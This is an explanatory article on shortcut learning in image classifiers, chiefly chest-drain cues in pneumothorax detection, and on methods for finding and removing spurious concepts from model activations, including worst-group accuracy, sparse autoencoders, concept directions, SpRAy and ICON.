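# Removing spurious concepts from a trained model by intervening on its concept activations

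## Shortcuts, concept activations and what it means to remove a concept

Concept removal is a method for correcting a neural network that bases its predictions on the wrong things. A network turns an image or a text into a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and computes its prediction from them. Some of these numbers, or combinations of them, track concepts that people can recognise, such as the colour of a stain, a ruler beside a mole or a tube in a chest. A reviewer who judges a concept irrelevant to the task can switch it off, either before the last stage of training or in the finished model. The usual target is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence for it, and that fails when the data change. A concept that a model can use in this way is called a spurious concept. Whether switching off a concept makes the model depend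 less on the shortcut is a separate question from how much accuracy the model loses.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on NIH-CXR14, a public American collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed were very often the ones without a drain. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set so that the team could score cases with and without a drain separately. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive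 image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

A clinic needs the opposite, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. A treated pneumothorax is usually benign, while an untreated one is life-threatening. The problem was not visible in the overall figure because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so these cases dominated the average.

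Collecting a bigger test set of the same sort would not have helped. Developers normally split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental regularity in the pool turns up in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the problem when the layout stays the same, so finding out which of them the network uses requires data in which the regularity breaks.

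In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) later tested pneumothorax detection with and without drains. They trained models on CheXpert, another large public set of chest X-rays, and varied only the pneumothorax patients in the test set. The AUC was 0.85 when all of these patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On images from NIH-CXR14, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66. None of the comparison patients had a drain, so the experiment could not show whether a drain by itself causes a false positive. Treated cases might also be easier to detect for some other reason.

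Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, largely answer that objection. They built a CheXpert training set in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other cases had none, then tested on all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. An ordinarily trained DenseNet had an AUC of 0.995 on the images that fit the pattern. On the images that break it, pneumothorax without a drain and a drain without pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.226, which is far worse than guessing. The model ranked the patient with only a drain above the patient with only pneumothorax in roughly three pairs out of four.

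The effect is not always so large. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn by matching images with text, and all but one did better on X-rays with drains, by margins from slight to severe. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the activations of one such model and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But a program had assigned the drain labels for their patients without pneumothorax, and of five images they checked by eye, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was clearly visible. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are reason to be cautious about taking a small gap as evidence that a model is sound.

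Drains are the best-studied case, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists others from the medical literature: the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's ink on the skin, and the letters that mark left and right on a film. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token that one hospital put on its scans, and based its predictions on each hospital's pneumonia rate. Such a cue is an artefact if it comes from how the image was made. The literature has no settled vocabulary, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other names for shortcuts. Some shortcuts are invisible to people, so a reviewer cannot recognise them and switch them off.

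### Worst-group accuracy and the Waterbirds benchmark

The standard way to expose a shortcut is to stop averaging. Take an invented test set of 1,000 chest X-rays and a "classifier" that does nothing except report whether it has found a drain:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 80 images, 100% correct | 20 images, 0% correct |
| **No pneumothorax** | 45 images, 0% correct | 855 images, 100% correct |

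Its average accuracy is 93.5%, even though it uses no information about the lungs. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group is one combination of the label and the spurious concept, or one cell of the table. Here it is 0%.

Most methods report this number on Waterbirds, a benchmark of composite photographs that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The team cut birds out of an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally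 often on both backgrounds.

An ordinary ResNet-50, trained until it fitted the training images perfectly, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues compute the average by weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data, because the test set is balanced and the training set is not. The 97.3% therefore estimates accuracy on new data with the same imbalance as the training set. A plain average over the balanced test images would be lower.

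The 60.0% worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained. With a strong penalty on large weights, the same kind of network scored 21.3% in the worst group, and after a single pass through the data it scored 6.7%, though its average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. A correction method's improvement can therefore look small or very large depending on the baseline chosen. In the same experiments, Group DRO, a training procedure that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, reached 84.6% in the worst group with the strong penalty and 86.0% with the single pass. These results are a useful upper reference, but Group DRO needs to know the group of every training image, and concept removal tries to avoid that labelling.

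Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in text. Their model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" and "nothing" were correlated with contradiction in the training data because of how crowd workers wrote the examples. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire made a harder version of the bird task. In their training set of 2,066 birds, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land. The background therefore predicts the label as well as the bird does, and methods that give more weight to exceptions cannot help because there are none. After ordinary training, DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, reached 51.6% accuracy in the worst group.

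They did the same with the drain. They took 576 CheXpert patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, kept a ready-made X-ray network fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on data balanced across the four groups still reached only 56.0%, so part of the failure had nothing to do with the shortcut. A classifier can do badly on a group because the group is small or its cases are hard, which makes worst-group accuracy an indirect measure of shortcut learning. The test set also has just 25 patients in each group, so a single prediction changes a group's accuracy by four points.

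Waterbirds is an easy case for any removal method because bird and background occupy different pixels, and the background has no bearing on what the bird is. In medical images, however, an artefact can lie on top of the relevant tissue, or be a slight shift in colour or brightness with no particular location (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*).

### Encoder, head and the units between them

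Switching off a concept requires choosing a layer at which to split the network into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of activations, and a head, which turns those activations into a prediction. The split can be made at any layer, but the choice matters. Pedersen and colleagues attached a small classifier to each of the 16 blocks of MedCLIP's image encoder. The classifiers' confidence was similar for patients with and without drains in the early blocks and diverged only from the thirteenth onward. They interpret this as consistent with earlier experiments on artificial shortcuts, in which compact objects affected late layers and noise spread over the whole image affected early ones. The evidence from real X-rays is limited, but it suggests that no single layer suits every artefact.

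If the encoder had picked up only the drain, removing the drain would leave nothing to diagnose with. An experiment by Kina and Petersen is encouraging for concept removal because it shows that the encoder had also picked up signs of disease, which the head was using badly. They left their trained DenseNet unchanged and rescaled its output scores, with one curve for patients with drains and another for patients without. The AUC on the pattern-breaking images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The rescaling uses only the old score and the presence of a drain, so it cannot add any information about the lungs. The scores must already have ranked patients by disease within each of the two groups, with a large bonus added for the drain. The AUC on the pattern-fitting images fell from 0.995 to 0.73, which gives an idea of how much of the original performance came from the drain. The drawback of rescaling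 as a remedy is that someone must tell the system whether each new patient has a drain.

Switching off a single neuron, one number in the list of activations, often works poorly as a way to remove a concept. Pahde and colleagues explain that several neurons may respond to the same thing, and that one neuron may be "polysemantic", meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must store them as overlapping combinations. They have therefore looked for better units. Four kinds recur in the literature, and each yields concept activations, numbers that measure how strongly the model represents a given concept in a given input.

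#### Named concepts

The most direct approach is to write the list of concepts in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks of the form f(g(input)), where g predicts a fixed set of named concepts and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. Their medical example grades arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The average error in the grade was lower with the bottleneck (0.418) than without it (0.441). On a 200-species bird task, however, the best bottleneck model did worse than an ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9% of birds compared with 17.5%.

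The design was meant to let a doctor correct a concept. If g predicts a bone spur but the radiologist sees a smudge, the radiologist overwrites the value and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that this intervenes on the model's predicted value, not on the knee. It also corrects only one case at a time, whereas removing a concept holds its value constant for every patient from then on.

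The named list often omits shortcuts because someone must label the training images for every concept on it, and people label bone spurs but seldom drains or scanner types. More recent versions avoid the labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts, a model trained on captioned images scores how well each phrase matches each image, and a linear head learns from the scores. This makes it easy to add "hospital equipment" to the list, but it does not ensure that the activation with that name measures hospital equipment. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concept predictions of bottleneck models back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A concept's activation can also carry information about other concepts, or about the label, beyond what its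 name covers. Because of this leakage, a drain can influence the prediction through "bone spur" or "enlarged heart" even when it is not on the list.

#### Image-patch prototypes

A prototype represents a concept with an example instead of a name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design with a bird classifier, ProtoPNet. Its encoder divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and describes each patch by a vector. The model also holds ten learned prototype vectors for each species, and training ties each of them to an actual patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new image, the model measures the distance from every patch to every prototype, converts small distances into high similarity scores, and keeps only the best match for each prototype. A weighted sum of these scores determines the class. In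 the paper's worked example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 on the prototype for that species' head and 1.45 on the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head.

PIP-Net is a later variant in which the weights cannot be negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version for chest X-rays with 768 prototypes, which can only add evidence for a diagnosis, never subtract it. Removing a prototype from such a model can therefore only lower scores. Nobody has to list the concepts beforehand, and if drains help to predict pneumothorax, training may well produce a prototype of drain tubing. However, each prototype is local, so it suits a drain or an ink mark much better than a faint tint across the whole slide.

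#### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its job is to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring features out of a large dictionary. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, used one on microscope slides of tissue. Write x for the activations that the image encoder produces for one patch of a slide, 512 numbers in their case. The autoencoder first computes the concept activations:

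h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The result h is longer than x, with 2,048 entries. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of feature vectors f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each entry of h:

x̂ = h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + h₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h₂₀₄₈|)

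The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, weighted by λ, penalizes activity and pushes most entries of h to exactly zero. On average, only ten of the 2,048 features were active for any one patch, and only 74 were ever active.

The loss does not require each feature to stand for one recognisable thing, though that is the hope. It contains only an error term and a penalty on activity, so if two things nearly always occur together, a single feature for the pair gives a lower loss than two separate ones. This is a problem for removing shortcuts, because a shortcut by definition tends to occur with the label. If a feature fires for "drain and collapsed lung", keeping it preserves the shortcut, and removing it also removes evidence of the disease. Sun and colleagues showed the features to a pathologist, who judged that 75% of those found on one dataset and 86% on another had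 a single meaning. These are good figures for a method that is not told what to look for, but a sizeable minority of features still mix meanings.

Conversely, one concept can be spread over many features. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on chest X-rays, picked the 120 that best separated pneumothorax from the rest, and had a language model rate each for whether it marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Twenty-four scored at least eight out of ten. Some marked a tube across the right side of the chest, others one across the middle. Switching off only the most drain-like feature would leave the other 23 in place.

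#### Concept directions

The last kind of unit is a direction estimated from examples. One runs images with and without the concept through the encoder and finds the direction v in activation space along which the two sets differ. This is called a concept direction, or concept activation vector, and there are several ways to estimate it. The concept activation of an input is v·x, which measures how far x lies along v. Pahde and colleagues note that the main advantage is that a direction can represent any concept for which one has examples, even if no neuron or dictionary feature matches it. The drawback is that someone must already suspect the shortcut and be able to find images that show it, whereas prototypes and dictionary features can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

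### What switching off one term does

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, treat prototypes and text-named concepts as one kind of model: something that extracts concept activations, followed by a simple layer, typically linear, that predicts from them. Sparse autoencoder features fit the same mould. For a class c the head computes

score(c) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + bias

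where each h is a concept activation and each w the weight that the head gives that concept for class c. The product wh is the concept's contribution. Zeroing a concept means setting its h to zero for every input, which deletes one product from the sum and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumothorax head uses two concepts. A drain has weight 3, and a visible lung edge, which is a real sign of collapse, has weight 2. The bias is −2.5, and a score above zero counts as a positive finding.

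| Patient | Drain | Lung edge | Score before | Score after zeroing the drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Before zeroing, the head misses the untreated patient and wrongly flags the healthy one with a tube. Zeroing the drain activation removes the false alarm, but the head still misses the untreated patient, whose drain activation was already zero, and now misses the treated patient too. Yet both sick patients now score above the healthy one, so a lower threshold or a refitted head would separate them. The same intervention can therefore improve a ranking measure such as the AUC while reducing accuracy.

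An activation of zero does not always mean that the concept is absent. If the designers standardised the activations by subtracting the average from each, zero is the average value, and an image without the concept has a negative activation. Some heads are also only partly linear. The slide classifier of Sun and colleagues adds up thousands of patches, each weighted by an attention score that the model also computes from the concept activations. Zeroing one concept can therefore shift the weight of every patch and change the contributions of concepts that the reviewer meant to leave unchanged.

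A concept direction v has no separate term to delete, so we subtract from the activation x its component along v, which is called projection. If v has length one and the head is linear with weights w, projection removes exactly the direction's contribution to the score, (w·v)(v·x).

### Reliance and readability

The expression (w·v)(v·x) also separates two aims that people often conflate when they talk about removing a concept. The factor v·x measures how much of the concept the activations contain, and w·v measures how strongly the head weights it. Either factor can be set to zero without changing the other.

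If w·v is zero, the model has stopped using the concept along that direction, although anyone who inspects the activations can still tell which patients have a drain. The prediction's dependence on the concept is called reliance. If v·x is the same for every patient, the concept has become unreadable along that direction, which no longer distinguishes patients with drains from those without. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that screens job applications. The program may well represent the applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender.

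The aim in shortcut learning is to make the model rely less on the spurious concept. One way is to make the concept unreadable, since a head cannot use what the activations do not contain, but this goes further than the task requires. Kina and Petersen object that forcing the drain out of the activations also discards everything that goes with it, which may include information about the disease. Concepts whose representations overlap in this way are entangled, and removing one damages the other. Removal also destroys the model's internal drain detector, which a hospital might like to keep, if only to check what the model is doing.

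Whether a concept is unreadable also depends on the classifier used to read it. A linear classifier may fail to detect the drain in a set of activations where a more flexible one detects it easily, and if the model's head is also flexible, it can go on using the drain. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer relies on the drain.

Zeroing a unit in a concept model does not fully achieve either aim. It guarantees that the head ignores that unit, but it leaves the encoder unchanged, so the drain can still be read from the encoder. As Enouen and Galhotra observe, the remaining concepts may also carry part of the signal. One therefore has to measure whether the model relies less on the drain itself, rather than just on the unit labelled "drain".

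The cleanest way to test whether a prediction depends on a concept is to change the concept in the input, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. This is possible with Waterbirds, where Fel and colleagues tested every bird on both backgrounds. Chest X-rays rarely come in pairs that differ only in the chest drain, so medical studies mostly compare groups of different patients. A weak result for one group may then mean either that the group is hard to classify or that the model still uses the shortcut. To test readability, one instead fits a new classifier to the activations and measures how well it detects the concept.

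## How reviewers decide that a concept is irrelevant

Switching off a concept takes a single operation once a reviewer has chosen it. To choose, the reviewer must decide what the concept represents and whether it should affect the prediction. For example, a dermatologist may quickly see that a feature responds to rulers but be unsure whether a ruler is evidence about the mole.

### What the reviewer sees and records

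Singla and Feizi set out a full review procedure for ordinary photographs in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). For each of 232 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, they chose five features of a trained network to review. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the selection rule, which multiplies a feature's average activation by the weight connecting it to the class and takes the features with the highest products. This product is the contribution wh of a linear head, averaged over images. Reviewing only five features per class keeps the work manageable, but reviewers never see a shortcut that ranks sixth or lower.

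In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), the reviewers were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who saw two panels for each feature. One panel explained the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. The other showed the five images that activated the feature most strongly among those the model had assigned to the class, a heatmap for each image marking the pixels that mattered to the feature, and a version of each image altered to raise the activation further. For each feature, five workers judged whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background. The feature was labeled spurious if most of them chose "separate object" or "background". Of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature, 160 (about 14%) were labeled spurious.

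Five images are weak evidence of what a feature does in other images, so the same team ran another study in which workers checked whether the feature highlighted the same thing across the top 5% of images in the class.

The crowd workers' question is easy to answer for a photograph of a dog on a lawn, but it works less well in medicine, where a drain lies across the lung and a stain colours the tissue that matters. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss signals with no location, such as gender or race, because a heatmap cannot show them. Reviewing a medical model takes expertise, because the reviewer must judge whether a concept is evidence of the disease. For this reason, Sun and colleagues showed the features of their slide classifier to a pathologist. In a model with text-named concepts, the reviewer may see only a list of names. Enouen and Galhotra had six users pick the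 concepts to remove. A list is quick to read, but an activation may not measure the concept it is named after.

People do not always reject a model when they notice a problem with it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports a study in which participants looked at heatmaps from image classifiers, including one that relied on spurious backgrounds. They rated whether they would recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With every type of heatmap, most participants said that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings of the model that relied on backgrounds ranged widely, so many had noticed the problem without treating it as a reason to reject the model. Asking reviewers about one concept at a time at least spares them from having to judge the whole model on a vague sense that something is wrong.

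### Finding an artefact nobody has named

Much of the evidence that explanations expose shortcuts comes from experiments in which users already knew which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes this criticism and tests several kinds of explanation, including concept activations, on spurious signals that the user does not know in advance. It concludes that these explanations may be ineffective for detecting such signals.

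Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is meant to find unknown artefacts by sorting heatmaps in bulk. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain the method and test it under difficult conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image of a class. A common way to compute one is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. Repeating this down to the input divides the entire original score among the pixels.

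SpRAy then measures how alike any two heatmaps are. For heatmaps mᵢ and mⱼ the similarity is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The method keeps the values for each image's nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a network of images linked by similar heatmaps. If S is the matrix of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of each image's total, the next step is to find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. They supply a handful of coordinates for each image, and images with strong links to one another end up close together. A further program flattens the coordinates into a two-dimensional map.

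Each cluster on the map should represent one way the model reaches its decision. In Delzer and Bender's illustration, half of the handwritten zeros in the training data were red and all other digits were white. The zeros formed two clusters, one where the model had used the colour and one where it had used the shape. A reviewer looks at a few images from each cluster, works out what they have in common, and labels the whole cluster as having the artefact or not, instead of checking every image.

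On pixel heatmaps, the method works best when the artefact always appears in the same place. Pahde and colleagues applied it to a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, and found a cluster of images with the black circle that a microscope leaves around the lesion. Images with rulers were scattered, and formed a cluster only when the team clustered the relevance scores of an inner layer after discarding position information.

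Reviewers can also map the concepts instead of the images. Pahde and colleagues grouped the melanoma model's neurons by how the model used them, and found outlying groups that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. But when they artificially brightened the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the concept map did not clearly show this artefact, whereas they found it easily with SpRAy.

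In an earlier study, *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in a model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks bigger next to a younger child's hand, and the model could estimate age from the letter's size. Pictures of what individual concepts responded to revealed this shortcut, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it. A search with only one of these tools would have missed either the letter or the brightness.

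Any search for outliers can miss a shortcut that the model uses on most images, because such a shortcut is not an outlier. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into images of the gut and static into heart recordings, and these dominant artefacts did not always stand out. Modelling how the classifier typically reached its decisions, rather than looking for unusual cases, helped in such cases. An outlier can also be sound reasoning that the model seldom uses, for instance on a rare form of a disease, so Pahde and colleagues leave the final judgement to a domain expert.

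### How accurate SpRAy's labels are

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with little data and few exceptions to the shortcut, the conditions that make shortcuts dangerous. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images in two classes. In the versions with a symmetric pattern, 98% of each class followed the shortcut, giving two groups of 490 images and two of ten. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, applied SpRAy and compared its group labels with the true ones. The table gives the share of correct labels among the images that SpRAy assigned to each of the two rarer groups. The follicle data, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept their natural, milder imbalance.

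| Task | Shortcut | Correct labels in the two rarer groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 81.8% |
| Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 76.1% and 63.4% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% and 58.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels |

SpRAy placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and six of them (20%) belonged there. Only ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, so the method found six of the ten, whereas a random pick of 30 would on average have included fewer than one. This is useful for pointing a person towards suspicious images, but the group is a poor set of labels for fitting a concept direction because 24 of its 30 faces lack the bold watermark. The watermark was also a harder case than most, since it appeared on every face and only its opacity varied. In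 a version of the task with a less symmetric pattern, the method produced no usable labels.

Delzer and Bender also had more help in getting their good results than a real reviewer would have, because they knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on maps made with many different settings. For the squares, they got the clearest map from the sixth layer of the network. The map from the twelfth layer, next to the output, was worse, although that is where one would normally look first. They doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut could have reproduced their results.

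In two cases the images grouped by something other than the intended shortcut. Some tissue images, all in one class, had a black bar across part of the picture, which stood out far more than the colour cast that SpRAy was supposed to find. The blond and non-blond faces tended to group by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they had no true labels for either cue, but the black bar would be a useful find for someone searching for unknown artefacts. Their test measures how well SpRAy labels an artefact chosen beforehand, so it probably underestimates how well the method finds unexpected ones.

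### Refitting a concept direction as the labels improve

Poor initial labels matter less if a later step corrects them. Pahde and colleagues introduced the Reveal2Revise framework in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It repeats four steps: reveal a suspicious behaviour, build a model of the artefact from examples, revise the classifier, and evaluate it again. The 2025 version adds a loop in which people use the concept direction to correct the labels, and the corrected labels improve the direction.

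The annotator starts with a few images that show the artefact, perhaps from a SpRAy cluster, and fits a concept direction v that separates them from the rest. The annotator then sorts all images in the dataset by their concept activation v·x and inspects those with the highest activations that do not yet have the artefact label. Some of them contain the artefact, so the annotator corrects their labels, refits v and sorts again. This focuses the annotator's effort on the images most likely to be mislabelled.

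Pahde and colleagues tested the scores on rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays. They inspected the top 1% by score of the images labelled as free of each artefact, and found rulers and pacemakers that the original annotators had missed. Scores from a fitted direction generally separated images with and without an artefact better than scores from the best single neuron. Directions from late layers picked out pacemakers, but those from early layers did not.

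The loop corrects labels only for the images that rank highest. An image with a drain positioned unlike any in the starting examples may get a low score and keep its wrong label through every round. An annotator can also misread what the direction represents. When Pahde and colleagues traced the microscope artefact back to the pixels, they found that the models responded mainly to the edge of the black circle and largely ignored the dark area, which a person would have outlined.

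### Present in the activations or used by the model

If a direction in a model's activations cleanly separates images with a drain from those without one, the drain can be read from the activations, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical problem for reviewers, because the usual tests can wrongly indicate that a model uses an artefact it has never seen.

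Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to classify skin lesions from images without the black microscope circle. They tested it on nine sets of images in which they added the circle to some of the melanomas and to no other lesions. The correlation between the circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. The model could not have learned this shortcut, so the circle's importance in the last two layers should have been zero. But when they measured importance with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to detect a concept from the activations, the circle's share of the total for all the concepts tested increased with the correlation, to as much as 12%. The scores from concept activation vectors were also high and varied without a clear pattern.

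The model's late layers represent melanoma, so if most melanomas in the audit set have a circle, a probe can predict the circle from the signs of melanoma. The probe can then score well because of this correlation in the audit images, even if the model doesn't represent the circle itself.

ICON, short for independent canonical concepts, replaces the question of whether a concept is readable with one about variance: how much of the variation in a layer's activations does each concept explain, once the other concepts and the label have had their share? The user supplies a few hundred images annotated with all the concepts. A technique called partial least squares then looks for the weighted mixture of concepts, with the label included, that varies most closely with some weighted mixture of activations. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, until a new one adds less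 than 1%. Within each mixture, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights and enters them into a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that it adds to the ones before it. For every layer, the shares add up to one:

shares of the concepts + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

In an invented example, a layer's main pattern of activity depends only on the disease and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. In the audit images, the disease and the drain have a correlation of 0.8. Alone, the drain appears to explain (0.9 × 0.8)², or 52%, of the variance in the pattern, so a probe would find it easily. But the disease goes into the regression first and explains 0.9², or 81%. The drain then explains no additional variance, so its share is zero.

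In the experiment with the circle, ICON gave the circle less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on all nine audit sets. Rane and colleagues also trained models on data in which up to 90% of melanomas had the circle. As that proportion rose, the circle's share of the importance in the output went from about zero to 43%. The circle was present in the early layers of both the clean model and a model with the shortcut, because it was in the images. It faded out about four layers before the output in the clean model but persisted up to the prediction in the model with the shortcut.

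In one brain-imaging study, a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults was right 60.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe ranked sex highly, but it also ranked the label itself, body mass index and a history of addiction highly, which leaves a reviewer with several candidates and no clear choice. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex and almost nothing further to drinking. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated lowered accuracy to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

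Giving all shared variance to the stronger concept protects against false alarms, but it can understate the weaker one. If a model relies mostly on the disease and a little on the drain, the overlap goes to the disease and the drain looks less important than it is. For a safety check, this may be a worse mistake than a false alarm. ICON also assumes that the activations represent concepts linearly, and it can assess only the concepts on the user's list. A large unexplained share suggests that something may be missing from the list but doesn't identify it. Rane and colleagues treat the results as candidates that need a follow-up test, such as the retraining they did for sex.

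### A language model as reviewer

Expert time is scarce, so Fel and colleagues tried reviewing concepts without experts. In their CheXpert experiment, where every training patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, the reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can also read images. It rated the 120 autoencoder features whose peak activation best separated the two classes in the training set.

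For each feature, the language model received a row of the five X-rays on which the feature fired most strongly, with a coloured overlay on the active patches. It was not given any labels for drains, or information about how often the feature fired or whether the feature was associated with disease or health. It returned a score from 0 to 10, a category, a short description and a confidence level.

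The team ran the review with two prompts. In the narrow one, they told the model that all the pneumothorax cases had a drain and asked it to score how specifically each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the general one, they didn't mention drains and asked it to look for any cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax but might occur with it in a particular dataset. On this prompt's scale, 0 meant real evidence, 5 meant neutral or ambiguous, and 10 meant clearly spurious. In both runs, they kept features that scored at least 8.

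The language model selected 24 features with the narrow prompt and 38 with the general prompt, and 18 were the same. One of the shared features marked a drain running obliquely across the lung. With the general prompt, the model also selected features for the leads and snaps of heart monitors near the shoulders, text burned into the top of the image, and the black strip along the bottom edge. These are plausible shortcuts, since a patient who is on a monitor and has a portable X-ray is more likely to be seriously ill. However, the general prompt named medical devices, image borders and burned-in text as examples of spurious cues, so the language model was sorting features into known types more than discovering new ones.

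Fel and colleagues used the selected features to find a concept direction, rather than switching them off. They scored 600 further X-rays by how strongly the features fired. Among the patients with pneumothorax, and separately among those without, they treated the top 40% as having the artefact and the bottom 40% as free of it, and discarded the middle. They took the average difference between the two sets as the direction. They also tried adding further directions along which the pairs of images differed, up to eight in all, to allow for drains on different sides and at different angles. The resulting subspace contained almost all of the direction they had computed separately from drain labels. Finally, they retrained the linear head with a penalty for relying on these directions.

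Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced training. The penalty closed most of this gap when it used a direction computed from drain labels. When it used the subspaces based on the language model's choices, several versions matched or exceeded 56.0%, and the two prompts did about equally well.

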